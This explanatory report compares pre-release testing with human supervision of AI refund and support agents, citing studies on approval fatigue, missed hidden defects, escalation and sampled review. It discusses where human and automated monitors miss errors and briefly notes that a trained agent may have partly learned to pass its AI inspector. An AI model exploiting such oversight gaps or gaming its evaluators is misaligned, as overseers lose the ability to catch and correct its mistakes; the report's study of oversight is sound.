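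If that happens, testing before release will have to change. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, points out that a model that learns from its work every day is no longer the model that passed the test, and suggests inspecting AI providers monthly or quarterly instead of checking once before deployment. A refund agent that learned this way might understand the scarf correction as well as an employee does, but it might also learn from a persistent customer that the 30-day limit is negotiable. To catch that within a day, the retailer would have to run its full suite of 600 scenarios every night. At 61 cents per conversation, that would cost about $11,000 a month.

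## What testing and human supervision each catch, and what they cost

*Human supervision* means people review, approve or correct an agent's work while the agent is in use. A manager can only correct a mistake that somebody has noticed. The head of returns found the scarf refund because she happened to read that conversation, one of about 10,000 that month. How much supervision catches depends on which conversations people check and how well they check them.

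### How companies check their agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in use or in a pilot. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the agent's work, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined people with LLM judges. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person steps in, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

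Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set, meaning a collection of cases with expected results. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. One reason was that data was scarce. A team whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval found no public data and spent months collecting and labelling its own. Another was that agents were customised. A company that builds voice agents gives each client different tools and local dialogue, so one client's tests don't work for another. Errors can also take time to show up, and the insurance team learns of some only through financial losses or delayed approvals. Testing is easier for the retailer, which has thousands of past cases, one returns policy and a refunds table that shows the result at once.

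With only 31 answers, the true share behind the 74% could be from about 57% to 86%, and many respondents came through the researchers' own networks. But larger surveys also show that people still do much of the checking. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which drew 1,340 responses in late 2025, about 52% of organisations ran tests on prepared cases and 37% evaluated live work. Among those that did any evaluation, 60% used human review and 53% used LLM judges. Of the respondents with agents in production, 23% did no evaluation. LangChain sells testing software, so its respondents may test more than most.

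In a May and June 2026 survey of 1,053 people by Notion and two partner companies, 90% of those using agents let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier. Most of these users still kept a person involved, but 25% of agent users allowed full autonomy. Human approval was the most common control, at 73%. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, a talk on the same survey, reports that informal "vibe" review remained the most common evaluation method. One practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) called such checks "irreplaceable".

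These surveys count how many companies use human supervision but don't measure how well it works, which depends partly on the kind of supervision. At the retailer, an employee could approve each refund before the agent pays it, a supervisor could read a sample of finished conversations, or staff could take over conversations the agent hands to them.

### Approving every action

Requiring a person's approval can stop a wrong payment before any money moves, if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the 97% figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

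Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people guarding their own work may do better. The drop during a session may be partly due to testers who clicked through requests quickly and so reached 50 sooner.

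Reports of real accidents support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 105 of them, problems with the user's review contributed to the damage. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to approve a refund can be just as uninformative if an employee sees only "Pay 45 euros to the customer's card?" and not how the customer paid or whether the agent checked her identity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan and earlier actions, and that current interfaces don't support this.

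The retailer requires approval only for refunds above 100 euros, so staff see fewer requests than if they had to approve every decision, and they have more reason to read each one.

### Reading a sample

Contact centres have long supervised human staff by reviewing a small sample of their work. Gartner's *Evaluate 100% of Service Interactions With Auto QA* puts the usual share at 2% to 5%. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* says less than 5%, and estimates that manual scoring is 70% to 80% accurate. Both firms were arguing for automation, but *LogiDebrief* (2025) reports a similar share for local emergency calls, where staff reviewed 3.32% of calls at 11.5 minutes each, or about 400 hours a month.

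People at AI companies review only a small fraction of what agents do. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

Even careful readers miss mistakes that look plausible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect without visible signs of failure. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

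One of the defects could easily occur at the retailer. The agent had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden defect, but only 35 attempts produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those, the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

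Attention may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but a supervisor at the retailer would usually read a long run of correct refunds before reaching a wrong one. In interviews before the experiment, one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

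A better display may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record that an agent shows its user. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A supervisor could similarly be misled by a refund conversation in which the agent verified the customer and explained everything politely but paid the wrong amount.

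Both studies were small, and neither tested refunds or professional supervisors. Reviewers probably do better when they know the work. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The retailer should therefore choose reviewers who know the returns policy over people who know a lot about AI.

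### Taking over when the agent escalates

If the agent decides which conversations to hand over, staff can spend their time on the difficult ones. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the cost of a wrong action with the cost of a person's time. The agent should escalate when the probability of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of the person's time. If four minutes of an employee's time cost 2 euros and a wrong decision costs 50, the agent should escalate when the probability of an error is above 2/50, or 4%.

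An agent that estimates its chance of error at 1% when it is really 10% will keep a case it should hand over. The paper found that escalation behaviour differs substantially between models, so the retailer should measure it again whenever it changes the model. Escalation also can't catch errors the agent makes because it doesn't know a rule, since nothing in the conversation gives it a reason to doubt itself.

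Even when the agent hands over to a person, that person may arrive too late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba in August 2024. The company randomly chose some of them to supervise an agent that handled some of their chats. In the chats suited to the agent, customer ratings fell substantially despite human supervision, although the chats were shorter.

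The result depended on why a person took over. When a problem was beyond the agent's abilities, workers preserved the quality of service. When software escalated the chat because the customer was already frustrated, workers were less successful, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Workers who stepped in earlier, on their own judgement, limited the damage. Alibaba didn't randomise the reasons for escalation, so frustrated customers might have given low ratings whoever took over. Only 17% of all chats received a rating, and the agent is old by current standards. Still, the retailer has good reason to let customers reach a person before the agent has repeatedly failed to help them.

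The experiment also showed a benefit in the chats that only people could handle, which workers switched away from less often when they had an agent.

### One rule and 20 customers a month

Suppose a customer pays for part of an order with a voucher and then returns the order. The retailer's staff have always restored the voucher as well as refunding the money, but nobody told the agent to do this. These returns come up in 1 of 200 conversations, or 50 a month. The agent doesn't restore the voucher in 40% of them, so 20 customers a month lose one.

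Each month, a supervisor reads 200 of the 10,000 conversations, chosen at random. Each of the 20 affected conversations has a 98% chance of going unread, so the chance that she reads none of them is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, and the chance that she reads at least one is 33%. On average, she takes two and a half months to read an affected conversation, and by then 50 customers have lost a voucher.

If the retailer tests the rule with 50 trials in which a simulated customer paid partly by voucher, the agent should fail about 20 of them. The chance that it passes all 50 is 0.6⁵⁰, less than one in 100 billion. Six trials would give a 95% chance of at least one failure. This assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it does with customers, and that the grader checks the voucher.

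| Method | Chance of meeting the error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read 200 random conversations a month | 33% a month | 13 hours a month |
| The same, but notice only half of the errors | 18% a month | 13 hours a month |
| Read 100 random conversations and 100 of the 500 rare ones | 99% a month | 13 hours a month |
| Run 600 scenarios that match real traffic, once each | 70% | $366 |
| Run 50 trials aimed at the rule | Almost 100% | $31 |
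| Run 10,000 trials of a suite with no voucher customers | 0% | $6,100 |

The costs assume four minutes per conversation read and 61 cents per trial, and exclude the time to write the scenarios. The third row assumes that all the voucher orders are among the 500 conversations a month that the retailer classes as rare. The supervisor can choose this sample without knowing about the voucher problem, as long as she knows that unusual cases deserve more of her time.

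Having staff approve each refund would probably expose the problem too, even if they were inattentive. Suppose they caught only 13.6% of the wrong refunds, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment. They would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 in a month, but about 17 customers would still lose their vouchers. One catch helps the retailer only if the employee reports it and someone looks for the other wrong refunds. If the employee just corrects the refund, the agent will keep making the same mistake.

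### What a correction costs

| | Testing before release | Supervision during use |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before any customer is affected | Before the action if staff approve it, otherwise days or months later |
| Coverage | Any rule that has a scenario, however rare | Anything real customers do, but only where a person looks |
| Unwritten rules | Missed until someone writes them down | Found when someone who knows the rule sees a case |
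| Repeatability | The same case can run again after every change | A similar case may not come up for weeks |
| Cost per correction | High for the first scenario, low for each rerun | Low for common errors, high for rare ones |
| Who bears the error | Nobody | The customer or the retailer, unless staff stop it |

The time spent per correction depends heavily on how common the error is. At an ordinary error rate of about 6%, the supervisor's 200 conversations contain 12 errors, so she spends a little over an hour for each one she finds. The voucher error occurs in only 1 of 500 conversations, so finding one by reading at random takes 33 hours on average. An employee who already knows the rule could write a scenario for it in perhaps half an hour.

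But at half an hour per scenario, a suite of 600 takes 300 hours to write, as long as it takes to read 4,500 conversations. Most of the scenarios will never expose an error. The retailer writes them all because it doesn't know in advance which ones will, and because it can reuse them.

Being able to reuse a test matters most after a repair. Once an engineer has told the agent about vouchers, 50 new trials show within minutes whether the instruction works. The supervisor's random sample contains about one voucher conversation a month, so she would need half a year to see six correct ones in a row, enough to be 95% confident that the agent makes the mistake less often than before.

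The two methods also put the cost of errors on different people. If each lost voucher is worth 15 euros, customers lose 300 euros a month while the retailer waits for its supervisor to find the problem. Some won't notice, and others won't think the loss is worth a complaint. When the agent pays too much, the retailer bears the loss and has a stronger incentive to look for the error.

### When supervision should do most of the work

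In *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake*, Scott argues that companies should treat an agent like a new employee, with a person approving every action for the first 30 days and then moving to spot checks as the agent proves reliable. The article comes from Workday, a software company, and includes no measurements, but the advice suits some businesses.

A small shop with 100 refund requests a month can read every conversation in under seven hours. Writing 600 scenarios would take 300 hours, enough time to read almost four years of conversations. The shop's agent would leave out a voucher about once every five months, and the owner could restore it the same day with an apology. The shop should still test for the few mistakes it can't undo, such as giving an address to a stranger.

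Supervision also makes sense while the business is still deciding what it wants. Users in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often changed their idea of a correct result as the agent worked, like the reviewers whose grading criteria changed as they read more outputs. If nobody has decided how much to refund for a lamp with a scratched base, 50 scenarios about scratched lamps would only test the agent against one person's guess. Reading 20 real cases first would lead to better scenarios.

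The main weakness of Scott's plan is that the probation lasts a fixed 30 days. In that time, the small shop has only a 39% chance of getting at least one request that involves a voucher, so the probation could easily end before the agent has had to apply the rule. The large retailer would get 50 such requests, but would have to spend 667 hours approving everything. It makes more sense to end the probation after a set number of cases of each kind, and to restart it when the model changes.

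Companies can also make supervision safer by limiting what an agent can do. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues let some agents read live systems but not change them, or made them available only to employees, who could spot errors before they reached a customer. For example, an agent's errors are reversible when it drafts refunds for staff, but many are not when it pays the refunds itself.

### When testing should do most of the work

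The case for testing gets stronger as the number of conversations grows. If the retailer grew to 100,000 conversations a month, reading 2% of them would take 133 hours instead of 13, while a run of the suite would cost the same. Frequent changes also favour testing, since no supervisor can recheck that the agent still verifies every customer after each of 40 edits a month. Testing is also better suited to errors that nobody can undo, such as giving an address to a stranger, because a supervisor reads the conversation only after the error has happened.

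The strongest objection to simulated testing is that a test measures only what its designers chose to check. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) gives an example from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that trained its own model to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service for food orders. A program checks each new version's results on simulated cases, and a separate inspection then looks for failures in the conversations. The first trained version completed substantially more cases than the same model before training, but the inspection also confirmed more failures in its conversations.

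Over the next five rounds of training, the share of simulated cases that the model handled correctly barely rose, from 93.0% to 94.1%, so a company that looked only at this measure would have seen little reason to continue. But the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4.

The inspector was another AI model, and similar inspections of live conversations supplied the failures used to train the agent, so the agent may have learned partly to pass the inspections. Live results suggest that much of the improvement was real, since customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to about the same level. Meituan's system inspects live conversations around the clock, covering far more than people could read, and a person makes the final decision on each release. Someone still has to keep the written procedures up to date,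 because the inspector judges the agent against them. If the procedures don't mention vouchers, for example, the inspector has no rule to apply to them.

The retailer should rely mainly on testing for the identity check, the refund limit and the 30-day rule, which are clear and come up constantly. Supervisors are more useful for damaged goods, gifts and upset customers, where staff often can't state the rule until they see a case.

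### From a supervisor's correction to a scenario

Once the supervisor has found the voucher error, engineers can add what she knows to the test suite. Her note has to state what she wanted, because an engineer who read only "wrong refund" would have to guess. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a system in which support staff record, during live conversations, which suggested reply they preferred, why they did or didn't use it, whether the information behind it was relevant, and what knowledge was missing. Training on these notes cut the time between model updates from months to weeks.

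At the retailer, each part of the supervisor's explanation can become part of a test:

| What the supervisor says | What the retailer does with it |
|---|---|
| "She paid 45 euros by card and 15 with a voucher." | Creates that order in the test database |
| "Give her the voucher back too." | Checks for a 45-euro refund and an active 15-euro voucher |
| "If it has expired, ask me." | Adds a second scenario that should end in a handover |
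| "Nobody told the agent about this." | Adds the rule to the agent's instructions |

The last remark matters because the agent could have known the rule and failed for another reason. For example, it might have correctly requested a new voucher, but the voucher system timed out and the retailer's software dropped the request. Rerunning the conversation may not reproduce the fault, since the voucher system will probably be working again.

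*Chronicle* (2026) describes a way to turn such an incident into a repeatable test. The software records the replies from the model and the tools during the original run. An engineer then runs the repaired code at chosen points and uses the recorded replies for everything else. A further check compares how many times the code makes each replaced call. In an experiment with six recorded failures, the tests flagged every unfixed incident and accepted both the fixes and harmless edits. The sample was small, and the retailer still needs fresh trials to see how the model would respond to a new instruction, because recorded replies can't show that.

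Once the suite includes the voucher scenarios, the supervisor can stop watching for this error and read other conversations. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have an LLM judge assess answers first, then send experts those it rates with low confidence and a random sample of those it rates with high confidence. The random sample is necessary because a judge that has no information about vouchers will approve a refund without one, with high confidence.

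Anthropic compares such combinations of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where the next slice stops an error that slips through a hole in the first. This works only if the methods miss different errors. If the head of returns writes the scenarios, approves the judge's instructions and reads the sample, none of these checks will catch violations of a rule she has forgotten. A colleague from accounts who reads 20 conversations a month might notice that the vouchers don't add up.
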